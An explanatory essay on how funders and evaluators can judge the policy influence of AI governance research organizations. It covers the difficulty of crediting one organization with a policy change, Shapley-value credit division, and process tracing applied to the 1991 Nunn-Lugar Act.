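# Assessing the policy impact of AI governance research organizations

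## What AI governance research organizations do and what counts as impact

AI governance research organizations are think tanks, institutes and university centres that study rules, policies and institutions for artificial intelligence and try to inform the people who make them. Their staff write reports, brief officials, advise AI companies and train people who want to enter the field. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020 by Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, defines governance to include not only legislation but also norms, processes, politics and institutions outside government, wherever these affect how AI turns out for society. Much of the money comes from philanthropists, who hope that governments and companies will handle AI better as a result. Assessing whether they do requires first deciding what would count as evidence.

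The organizations differ a good deal in size and audience. Five examples:

- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, publishes analysis for governments and AI companies and runs fellowships for newcomers to the field.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, gives policymakers data-driven analysis of what new technologies mean for security.
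- RAND, an American nonprofit that began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces, runs a Center on AI, Security, and Technology, whose researchers study the protection of advanced AI systems, the computing power they need and the misuse of AI in biology.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank under the California charity Rethink Priorities, works on AI standards, the governance of computing power and international governance.
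- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in London's government district, advises the UK government on extreme risks such as engineered pandemics and major accidents with AI in critical infrastructure.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded several of these organizations. It recommended the $2.8 million grant to GovAI listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) and about $3 million for IAPS, and it gave $6 million to the RAND centre whose work the present one builds on. It is the only donor above $10 million in CSET's *Funding Policy*, and CSET announced in 2021 that its main funder had raised its total funding to more than $100 million over five years. CLTR's early money came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion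 site. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists both funders and reports total spending of $11.9 million for the year, almost double the 2024 figure.

Organizations differ in whether they accept company money and in who chooses their research questions. CSET lists a gift of between $1 million and $10 million from Google's charitable arm and much smaller ones from Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, while IAPS accepts nothing from for-profit organizations. RAND says that its clients and grantmakers, many of them government agencies, largely set its research questions, but that researchers in its AI centre initiate much of the work themselves and donors cover the cost.

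*Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023), a study of think tanks funded by the German development ministry, distinguishes advisers, lobbyists, advocates and activists by whether they argue from evidence or from interests or values, and whether they cooperate with officials or confront them from outside. Advisers bring evidence to officials, as in a policy briefing. Lobbyists also cooperate with officials but argue for an interest, as when a company opposes a rule that would cost it money. Advocates press evidence from outside, and activists press interests or values from outside.

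AI governance research organizations mostly present themselves as advisers. CLTR offers the UK government "extra hands" on its *About* page. CSET states that it does not lobby for specific actions, though its publications may include a researcher's view of which actions would improve security. RAND also says it does not advocate particular policies. In practice, the line between advising and advocacy is blurred. Bressan and Hoxtell include lobbying among the things think tanks do while governments are drafting policy. Presenting themselves as advisers also makes it awkward for organizations to discuss their impact. An essay from the Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, describes organizations that avoid claiming influence because they fear being accused of advocacy or losing access to the policymakers they want to reach.

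### The chain from money to lower risk

A grant reduces a risk only by way of several intermediate events, and each method of assessing impact measures one or more of them:

1. Money, which pays for people and time.
2. Output: whatever the organization itself produces, such as a report, a briefing or a training course.
3. Attention: officials or company staff read the report, or ask for a briefing.
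4. Uptake: officials or companies visibly use the research, for example by citing it or adopting a recommendation.
5. A changed rule or company practice. This is an outcome, meaning a change in what people outside the organization must do or actually do.
6. Changed behaviour among those to whom the rule or practice applies, which is a further outcome.
7. Impact: a change in the thing that the whole effort was for, in this case a lower risk of harm from AI.

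Some writers use these words differently. In *What is Think Tank impact?*, Todd Moss draws on more than 30 years with at least seven think tanks to set out six steps: inputs, outputs, influence, impact, results and ultimate goal. He uses "impact" to mean the changed rule, which he thinks is where think tanks do their proper work. Lower electricity prices or longer lives come afterwards. A funder who sees the word in an annual report therefore has to check which step the writer means.

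Suppose a foundation gives an organization $200,000 for a paper on incident reporting. The researcher proposes that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should tell a government office about any serious safety incident within three days. The project may end without a paper because the researcher takes another job or finds that the idea is unworkable. Finding that the idea is unworkable would be worth the money, but it would not show up in any later step toward policy. If the paper is published, it may come out in the week of an election and go unread in government. Or one Senate aide may read it and like it, but her senator may not sit on the committee that handles the issue.

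Suppose a congressional aide copies a paper's three-day deadline for reporting serious AI incidents into a draft bill and cites the paper. The organization can now report uptake, but the bill may still die in committee, or pass with "three days" weakened to "as soon as practicable". If Congress enacts the deadline intact, company lawyers may read "serious" so narrowly that no incident qualifies, or the office that receives the reports may have no staff to read them. Even if officials receive reports and act on them, the risk falls only if these were the incidents that mattered. It might rise if companies stop looking for problems that they would have to report.

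A grant must succeed at six steps to get from the first link in the chain to the seventh. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one grant in 64 would get all the way. At an 80 percent success rate per step, about one in four would. These rates are invented, but the difficulty of completing every step is one reason why funders such as Open Philanthropy accept that many grants will achieve nothing, in the hope that a few achieve a great deal.

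The chain also simplifies how influence works. Moss warns that influence never runs in a straight line. In his own best example, which skips a link, he and several allied groups worked for years to end the World Bank's ban on nuclear power projects, and succeeded without publishing a report or holding a public event. The Hewlett Foundation essay distinguishes instrumental use of research, where findings shape a specific policy, from conceptual use, where they change how officials think about a problem. Conceptual use may leave no citation or identifiable rule. The chain is therefore more useful for identifying which link a piece of evidence bears on than for predicting how influence will occur.

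### Where the claims sit

Complete chains from research to impact exist, and Open Philanthropy describes one from outside AI. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later spoke of its "astounding effect". After the briefing, Carter stayed to draft legislation with the senators' aides. Congress created a programme to secure and dismantle the weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Only the last link, a lower chance of a stolen bomb going off, is inferred, and the inference is fairly safe.

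By Carter's own account, however, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he walked in. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. If the staff would have drafted much the same law anyway, the report's counterfactual impact was small, even though Nunn admired it.

The claims that AI governance research organizations publish usually stop well short of the last link. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counts eight major reports and over 40 media features, which are outputs and attention. It also claims "real legislative impact", citing two US bills that incorporate the institute's research. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make it possible to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling to the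 Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. In the terms above, this is fairly strong uptake, since a bill is much closer to a rule than a newspaper quotation is.

Neither bill was law at last report. The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously, but it still needed a House vote, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The Chip Security Act cleared a House committee in March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July it was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In mid-November it was still one of three chip bills under consideration there, and the Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking requirements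 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Even if the bill becomes law, the institute's idea might not be put into practice. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the version that the House committee passed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. By that reading, the Commerce Department can choose among about four options, including chips that signal their own location and periodic inspections. The department could therefore carry out the law in full without using location signals. It is also unclear whether the provision would exist without IAPS's work, because CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* also assesses the viability and cost-effectiveness of this kind of verification.

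GovAI's account of its year is similar. Its "Outputs" section is a list of publications. Elsewhere GovAI reports that its director of policy and research served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models, that its researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and that about 60 percent of its fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The first two are closer to a change in rules or practice than any count of papers is. But neither GovAI nor IAPS estimates how much its work lowered any risk. Both organizations also ask for donations in these documents, so the documents probably cover successes more fully than failures.

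Think tanks commonly have trouble measuring their impact. Bressan and Hoxtell spoke to representatives of 16 think tanks around the world. None claimed to have a measurement system that they found useful in all respects, and most doubted the value of at least some of the figures they were collecting. Outputs and media mentions are easy to count, but the later steps towards policy impact may take years and involve many other actors. Pressure to produce numbers can also give staff a reason to prefer work with a small but visible effect over work that might achieve more, such as confidential talks between experts and officials.

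### Who wants to know

Funders drive much of this measurement. Most donors Moss knows have no interest in press coverage or panel appearances for their own sake; they want their money to lead to some change in the world. They also have to decide what to fund next, so past successes matter to them mainly as a guide to future ones.

Staff have mixed motives for measuring their impact. They want to learn which kinds of work influence policy, and Bressan and Hoxtell found that many welcome measurement for that reason. They also have to raise next year's budget, and a list of bills linked to their work helps more with that than an honest account of which bills would have been written anyway.

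Critics worry about influence itself. Centre Think Tank's *Following the money* (2025) ranks over one hundred British think tanks and similar bodies on transparency. In its foreword, the journalist Peter Geoghegan argues that public trust depends on people being able to see who pays for such influential political actors. Someone with this concern will treat a long list of policy successes as a reason to examine the donors more closely, and may believe claims of influence that a sceptical funder would discount.

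Officials' questions help set the research agenda at CSET and RAND. Officials can best judge whether an answer was sound and arrived in time, and are poorly placed to say whether it lowered a risk. But they may know of effects that outsiders cannot see, such as a briefing that persuaded a department to drop a bad proposal before it was published.

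## Why credit for a policy change is hard to assign

Even an official who attended every meeting on a bill may be unable to say how much one organization's paper mattered. Part of the difficulty is missing information, and part is logical, because a decision with several causes may have no single correct division of credit. Some obstacles inflate claims of influence and others hide real influence, so a funder cannot correct for them by discounting every claim at the same rate.

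### Many contributors and redundant causes

"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, sets out much of the problem. Its main example is the US health care law of 2010. Advocates had spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Think tanks and advocacy groups had given the presidential candidates a workable plan, foundations had paid for round tables with small business groups that could have blocked reform, and academics at Dartmouth College had shown how to contain costs while improving services. None of them can claim sole credit for the law. Campaigners for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions made a similar effort, with support from large companies and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference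 may have been mainly luck. If so, anyone who compares the two campaigns to learn which tactics work will draw the wrong lessons.

The White House received about 10,000 comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, about 755 of them from organizations. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the organizations' comments with the final plan. Three common requests appear in the plan: AI education and training, more energy and data centre infrastructure, and collaboration between government and industry. Every organization that asked for AI education can truthfully report that the plan contains what it recommended, but the match does not show that its comment, or all the comments together, caused the White House to include it.

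An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it, so removing any one changes nothing. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, a vote that EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) mentions. The moratorium would still have failed with any one of the 99 votes removed. The but-for test removes one party and leaves everything else as it was, so by that test no senator made a difference, and neither did an organization that persuaded only one of them.

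According to Hitchcock (2007), many authors treat such cases as counterexamples to the idea that an effect must depend on its cause, and none of the proposed repairs is entirely satisfactory. A related puzzle is preemption, where the actual cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. David Lewis based the best-known theory of causation on the but-for idea in 1973, but doubts about preemption led him to revise it fairly radically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains.

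When a policy change would have happened without a given organization's work, the reason is usually that another organization would have brought it about. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work or filled the same post, and it is often partial. If a second think tank would have published the same proposal a year later, the first one's effect is that the protection came a year earlier. If the second version would have been vaguer, the effect is the difference in wording. The same reasoning applies to a fellow who takes a government job that other qualified people wanted.

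### Lags and private conversations

Research often takes years to reach policy. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, cites an estimate from health research that findings take 17 years on average to pass into policy and practice. AI policy can move faster, but most AI governance research organizations are less than 17 years old. Siar also describes "knowledge creep", in which many related studies gradually change how officials think. An evaluator will miss most of this influence two years after a grant, and after 15 years will find too many studies to single one out.

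Evaluators who wait can also see which successes last. Teles and Schmitt contrast US airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was later undone bit by bit. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was undone faster. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and an organization that had counted one of its provisions among its successes had to remove that provision from the list.

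Much of the activity that might influence policy leaves no public trace. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) reports how Guy Lodge, then at the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, judged whether his institute still mattered. He took notice if the Conservative government went more than a week or two without calling the institute in for a briefing or an informal talk. Outsiders could not have counted those calls. Because such contact is private, real influence can go unseen, and nobody can check a false claim that a conversation with a minister changed her mind. Process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a decision against the evidence expected under each, can uncover some of this, but only if someone kept a record or is willing to talk.

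### Agreeable advice and missing failures

Officials choose whom to listen to. On Think Tanks notes that in the US Congress, Democrats tend to invite witnesses from liberal think tanks and Republicans from conservative ones. Siar describes a 1979 classification by the researcher Carol Weiss that includes a "tactical" use of research, in which policymakers cite it to delay action, deflect criticism or avoid blame for an unpopular decision. If an official decides first and then looks for a paper to cite, the citation doesn't show that the paper influenced the decision.

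The AI Action Plan fits this pattern in places. Only a few of the organizations that commented prioritized "woke AI", yet the plan made it a top priority. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, but the plan left it out. IAPP attributes such departures largely to the administration's own priorities. The administration may have granted other requests because it already wanted the same things.

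An organization can still influence officials who already agree with it, since they may need a draft text, a number or an answer to an objection. Ash Carter's report on Soviet weapons reached Senate staff who were already working on a similar scheme, and it may have improved the scheme or sped it up. In such cases the organization affects the policy's details and timing, which are harder to see than the decision itself.

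Organizations then choose which episodes to report. On Think Tanks describes websites full of cases that trace "too-good-to-be-true pathways" from research to a decision, and contrasts them with failures that think tanks rarely advertise. British development think tanks opposed the merger of the aid department into the Foreign Office, which went ahead. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the pandemic, although for most of that time the education ministers were former directors of two of the country's leading think tanks. Think tanks had not made a convincing public case against the closures. The article concludes from examples like these that politics always outweighs think tanks' evidence. "Always" goes too far, because selected failures are no more representative than selected successes.

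Selective reporting matters most when success is partly random. Suppose an organization recommends 40 provisions in a year, and governments adopt 5 percent of such provisions for unrelated reasons. The organization can expect two successes to report even if nobody reads its work. A funder needs to know about the other 38 recommendations to judge whether those two are evidence of influence.

### One provision and three claimants

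Dividing the credit would not be simple even with complete information. Suppose organizations A and B each recommend that frontier developers report serious incidents within three days, and official C argues for it in government. The provision passes if C acts and at least one of A and B has recommended it, so in this case it passes. Call the value of its passing 1.

If either A or B had written nothing, the other's paper would still have given C what she needed. Without C, the provision would have failed. The but-for effects are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. This seems unfair to A and B, since the provision would also have failed if neither had written anything.

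The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit that takes such combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at RAND, introduced it in the early 1950s. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, list every order in which the parties could join, note how much each party adds at the moment it joins, and average over all the orders. Three parties can join in six orders:

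| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

C completes the set in every order except the two in which she joins first. In those two, whichever organization joins next completes it.

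The shares add up to 1, the value of the one provision that passed. If A, B and C each claimed full credit instead, their claims would add up to three provisions, and a foundation that funds both A and B would count two if it added up its grantees' claims. But-for effects also total 1 in this example, but they don't always. If the provision had required all three parties, each would have had a but-for effect of 1, for a total of 3. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example where they total 0. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either man changes nothing, but each has a Shapley value of one half.

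The shares depend on how the parties are counted. If ten organizations had made the same case instead of two, C's share would rise to 10/11 and each organization's would fall to 1/110. If C is really a minister and her adviser, both of them necessary, A's share drops from 1/6 to 1/12, although A did the same work. In Sempere's invented example about vaccination reminders, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinated people when the government counts as one party, and about 45,000 when it counts as ten agencies. The calculation also requires knowing whether B's paper would have been enough without A's, which private conversations and selective reporting tend to obscure.

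### What a funder needs for the next grant

The figures so far describe a finished event, but a funder deciding whether to pay for A's paper may not know whether B will write one. Suppose that C will act if anybody makes the case, and that B will make it with probability 0.8 whatever A does. A's paper then raises the probability that the provision passes from 0.8 to 1, so its expected effect is 0.2. If C has only an even chance of acting when someone makes the case, the expected effect falls to 0.1.

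Suppose the funder pays for A's paper, and B publishes too. A's but-for effect is then 0, but this does not make the grant a mistake, because it protected against the one-in-five chance that B would not publish. Whether an expected 0.2 of a provision was worth funding depends on what the paper cost and what else the funder could have done with the money.

To choose the next grant, a funder needs to estimate the expected difference it will make, given what others are likely to do. Past but-for effects and Shapley shares are at most evidence about that difference. Shapley shares can mislead because they reward redundant work. If C already has B's paper, a second paper from A would still give A a share of 1/6 (about 0.17). The same money could pay A to work on a neglected provision worth a tenth as much, with a willing official and no other organization involved. A's Shapley share there would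 be half of 0.1, or 0.05. A funder who ranked grants by Shapley share would therefore fund the redundant paper, which changes nothing, instead of the work on the neglected provision, which adds 0.1. Treating B's finished paper as fixed and leaving B out of the list of parties avoids this by bringing A's share down to 0, but that amounts to applying the but-for test.

Dividing credit can also make a necessary partner look unimportant. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) retells a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which four people can together save a hundred lives, but the mission fails if any one of them stays away. One of the four could instead save fifty people alone. Sharing the credit equally gives each person 25 lives, so the solo rescue looks better. But if the other three have already committed, leaving them means that fifty people survive instead of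 a hundred.

Sempere prefers Shapley values for decisions as well, and gives an example to support this. Twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something alone worth 10. If each considers only the but-for effect of joining, they all join and produce 100, when working separately would have produced 200. The 2026 essay responds to a similar case by considering what the others would actually do. If one person's refusal would lead the rest to work alone too, refusing is also better by the but-for test. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the answer depends on whether the other parties' choices are already settled or still respond to one's own. A reader's comment under the essay usefully distinguishes sharing out credit fairly from choosing what to do.

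Funders of AI governance often respond to one another's choices. If two foundations each assume that the other will probably pay for work on incident reporting, both may hold back and nobody does it. They can solve this by agreeing who will pay, without calculating shares of credit. A foundation that supports both A and B should also ask what would happen if it dropped both grants. In the example, the provision would survive the end of either grant alone but not the end of both. Parfit once thought that even a person acting alone must consider what a group does together, a view he calls his own mistake in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). A foundation that pays for both organizations can accept either view, because the joint effect follows from its own decision.

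All these sums assume that the provision does good. If it does harm, the same arithmetic divides blame.

### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means assigning a share of an outcome to one of its causes. Contribution is the weaker claim that an organization was one of the causes. Experiments can establish attribution for a job-training course by comparing applicants who got a place with those who did not. Siar notes that such methods do not suit policy influence, where an acceptable comparison case is hard to find. For example, researchers cannot compare Congress with an identical legislature that never received an organization's paper.

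In the example, A can claim contribution because its paper and C's action were together enough to produce the provision, and C's action alone was not. An organization D that published on the same subject cannot claim contribution if its work never reached C or her advisers. Evidence that C read A's paper and used its argument would support A's claim, and gathering it doesn't require knowing what B would have done.

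The weaker claim, that an organization contributed to a policy change, is easier to defend but less useful. Dozens of organizations may have contributed to one law, from the group that drafted the text to one whose briefing an aide vaguely remembered. Knowing that two applicants both contributed therefore does little to help a funder choose between them. It is best to treat contribution as a first test, then ask how easily someone else could have supplied the same thing.

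### Judging the organization over many episodes

Teles and Schmitt propose that funders evaluate an advocacy organization's long-term strategic capacity, meaning how well it reads political changes, understands its opponents and adapts, instead of trying to score single wins. They recommend that funders make many different bets and judge the returns on the whole portfolio. They also say grant officers should follow the politics closely enough to form their own view, and read what grantees write instead of demanding metrics. In a later interview with the consultancy Firetail, published as *A shield not a sword*, Teles said that a bill may pass by luck despite a terrible strategy, which is why "people almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

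A funder who learns only that an organization has had a success learns little about its skill. Suppose that 10 percent of a skilled organization's campaigns succeed, and 5 percent of an unskilled one's. After ten campaigns, the skilled organization has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and the unskilled one has a 40 percent chance. A longer record is better evidence, but an organization may need more than a hundred campaigns before its wins clearly reveal its skill, and few AI governance research organizations have run nearly that many. In practice, funders who judge organizations rather than individual campaigns have to rely on something besides results.

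The main objection to Teles and Schmitt's proposal is that it relies largely on reputation. They want to know which organizations their peers trust and policymakers take seriously, and they concede that these sources are biased. Rivals for the same money may judge each other too harshly, friends may judge each other too generously, and all advocates have reason to overstate their own importance. AI governance is a small field in which a few funders support many of the organizations, so overly generous judgements are a real risk. The article offers little evidence that expert judges pick well. In *how to evaluate advocacy*, Levine praised the article's experience and reflection but noted that it has little data and few citations.

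Staff of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds American education reform, also replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King argued that a funder can judge advocacy by verifiable evidence if it agrees on the measures with the grantee in advance. Each measure specifies who will achieve what, how much, by when, and how anyone will know. Their example is a 2009 report on teacher evaluation that the foundation helped fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech soon afterwards, which they took as objective evidence of impact. For a second report, the expected outcomes were media coverage and downloads.

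Agreeing on measures in advance guards against selective reporting, because the grantee can no longer choose afterwards what to count. It does much less about the other obstacles. Coverage and downloads show attention, and the secretary may have cited the report because he already agreed with it. A funder could also record in advance the judgements that Teles and Schmitt recommend. One tool for this is the framework in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, which scores a proposed campaign on nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing, and is meant to complement expert judgement. If a grant officer writes down these scores before the outcome, along with the chance of success with and without the grant, someone can later check whether the campaigns she rated highly succeeded more often. Her estimates of success without the grant would remain mostly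 untestable.

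## Reconstructing how a single decision was made

An evaluator can sometimes learn how much an organization influenced a decision by reconstructing who wrote which draft, when, and after talking to whom. Process tracing is the most rigorous way to do this. It needs no comparison group, so it suits a decision that happened only once.

Suppose an organization claims that its paper gave a Senate aide the three-day deadline for reporting AI incidents in her bill. The evaluator works through five steps:

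1. State the claim precisely enough to test. "Our paper shaped the bill" is too vague, but "the aide took the deadline from our paper" will do.
2. List the rival explanations. The aide may have taken the deadline from another think tank, or from the 2022 US law that sets a 72-hour limit for reporting major cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts in drafts, emails, calendars and testimony. If she copied the cyber law, her draft probably shares other wording with it.
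4. Look for the evidence, and note what is missing as well as what turns up.
5. Judge which explanation makes the evidence least surprising.

Some evidence counts far more than the rest. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described one useful test, the hoop test, in a 1997 guide to research methods. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Suppose the claim is that a paper published in March led to a policy's three-day deadline. If a dated draft of the policy from February already contains the deadline, the claim fails. If the deadline first appears in April, the claim survives, but so does the same claim by anyone else who proposed a three-day deadline before April.

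Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, nearly proves the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only slightly. If the paper cites the wrong section of a statute and the bill repeats the mistake, the aide almost certainly copied it. If the bill doesn't repeat the mistake, she may still have used the paper and corrected the error.

The table gives invented probabilities for an evaluator who starts out thinking the claim 30 percent likely.

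| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after finding the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft with the deadline predates the paper (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| The bill repeats the paper's mistake (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The result in the second row depends mostly on the 1 percent. If other papers had made the same mistake, so that the chance of finding it in the bill without this paper's influence was 10 percent, finding it would raise the evaluator's belief only to 46 percent. Even a perfect smoking gun establishes only that the paper contributed, not that it had counterfactual impact. An aide who copied the deadline from one paper might have taken it from the cyber law if she had never seen the paper.

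### The Nunn-Lugar Act

The 1991 law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons is a good case to practise on, because many of the participants later wrote about it. The historian Benjamin Soskis compared their accounts for a study of what foundations had contributed, published as *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013). The main events of 1991 took about three months:

- Late August: a week after the failed coup against Gorbachev, Congressman Les Aspin proposes $1 billion in humanitarian aid. At about the same time Senator Nunn visits Moscow and comes home convinced that the United States must help the Soviets keep control of their weapons.
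- Late October: Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, asks a group of senators for help with storing and dismantling warheads.
- 13 November: Nunn and Aspin withdraw a joint $1 billion plan after opposition from both parties.
- 19 November: Ash Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar on the foundation-funded Harvard report, then stays to draft a bill with their aides.
- 21 November: Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast, and Harvard releases the report.
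- 25 November: the Senate adopts the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8.

The strongest claim for the foundations comes from the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, which credits a foundation-funded team from Harvard and Stanford with conceiving the approach in 1990 and 1991. If Nunn got the idea from Carter's briefing on the Harvard report, he should not have had it earlier. But the plan he withdrew six days before the briefing already offered American help to transport, store and dismantle nuclear weapons, so the claim that the briefing gave him the idea fails a hoop test. The idea could still have reached him more gradually, since Carter and his colleague William Perry recalled meeting both senators often at events that the Carnegie foundation sponsored. Notes that Nunn's staff made in September 1991 might show whether those meetings had shaped the withdrawn plan.

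There is better evidence that the report shaped the text of the law. Carter was present at the drafting, so he had the opportunity to influence it, and the claim passes a hoop test. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) also contains something close to a smoking gun. Nunn told the Senate that the Harvard study's key conclusion was that the Soviet upheaval posed three types of danger: unstable control over the weapons in the new states, "seizure, theft, sale or use", and transfers abroad. The amendment lists the same three dangers, in the same order and in nearly the same words, and the list survives in the enacted law, *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). Coincidence is very unlikely, though Nunn's aides could have fitted his summary of the study to the bill's wording. Comparing the summary with the study itself,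 *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), by Carter, Miller and colleagues, would test this.

The matching passage explains why Congress was acting but does not set out what the government may do. The core of the programme, help with transport, storage and destruction, came from the withdrawn plan. Nunn credited Senator Jesse Helms with the condition that Americans be able to verify the destruction. Carter's admission that the senators' aides already had a similar scheme is credible because it reduces his own credit. The aides' drafts from before 19 November would show how much of the design depended on him.

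The report's influence on the votes is the hardest part to judge. Soskis notes that writers on the Act treat the withdrawn plan as a kind of scientific control, because the Senate resisted help for the Soviets, heard Carter, and then voted for it by a huge margin. But other things changed in those twelve days. Lugar, a Republican, became a leading sponsor, and the sum fell from $1 billion to at most $500 million. The sponsors also left out the food aid and presented the rest as a "national security issue, not a foreign aid issue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*. Any of these changes could have won votes without the report.

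Nunn's remark that the report had an "astounding effect" is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. He made it at a White House forum in 1995, after Carter had joined the Defense Department with responsibility for the programme. A senator who valued the report because it supported what he already believed might well have said the same. In the fuller passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, Nunn also puts the briefing in early November and says that building a consensus took three to four weeks, when it took six days. His decision in November 1991 to put the study's conclusions into the official record of Congress is better evidence, because it shows that he expected them to persuade colleagues.

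Several colleagues gave other reasons on the day of the vote. Ted Stevens said that visiting Soviet scientists had made "a very, very compelling case" for assistance. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited warnings from the intelligence agencies and meetings with Gorbachev's advisers. Robert Byrd said that the debate itself had persuaded him. Lugar later told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that talks with the Soviets were "not the total impetus" for the bill but a significant motivation. Nunn and Lugar, however, wrote that senators dropped their objections once they knew Carter's analysis. The two explanations are compatible, and either might have been enough to carry the vote.

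The briefing's most likely effect was to make the law pass sooner. When Nunn withdrew his first plan, he said he would try again early the next year, though he feared election-year politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*. Without Carter, a similar law would probably have passed some months later, though there was a real chance of no law at all. Soskis also concludes that a similar bill might have passed without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so a few months could have mattered a great deal.

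To settle the matter, an evaluator would need to know where each of the 16 breakfast guests stood before and after 21 November, and which of them had also met Mikhailov. Carter's briefing mattered if senators who had heard only the Soviets stayed opposed until he spoke, but much less if they had already changed their minds. Some of this evidence may be unavailable. One of the aides who drafted the bill has died, and the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, describes much of the primary documentation as still secret in both countries. Memoirs are a poor substitute. For example, Carter and Perry dated the Senate vote to 28 November, but the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* is dated 25 November.

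Soskis could not establish whether the Harvard team would have done the study without the foundations' money. There is better evidence for the foundations' role in bringing people together. Carnegie's president arranged the meeting on 19 November, and a former member of the Harvard project told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that without established relationships the experts and the senators might never have connected.

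### Contribution analysis, outcome harvesting and bellwether interviews

Reconstructing a decision this way takes weeks of skilled work and depends on access to private papers. Soskis worked from published sources and left some of his main questions unanswered. Bressan and Hoxtell found that think tanks regard evaluation as outside their core work and struggle to get it funded. Several other methods take fewer resources or are suited to different questions.

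Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, begins with the organization's account of how its work was supposed to cause a change. The evaluator writes down each link and the assumptions behind it, gathers the existing evidence, lists other influences, and drafts a "contribution story". She then looks for the weakest link, collects more evidence there, and revises the story. In the Nunn-Lugar case the weakest link is between the briefing and the changed votes, so she would interview the breakfast guests before looking for another account of the briefing. An organization can do much of this from its own files in a few weeks. The danger is that the organization tests only its own story, and every link in that story can hold up even if the law would have passed anyway.

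Outcome harvesting, associated with the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau, works backwards from changes that have already happened. The evaluator reads reports and interviews staff, then writes a short statement for each change, saying who did something differently, when, and what the organization did to help. She then asks well-informed outsiders to confirm or correct the statements. This suits organizations that cannot predict their results, such as one whose briefing unexpectedly leads a ministry to drop a proposal. It takes a lot of staff time and depends on outsiders who have no reason to flatter. Because it starts from changes someone noticed, it tends to miss failures and any influence the staff never heard about.

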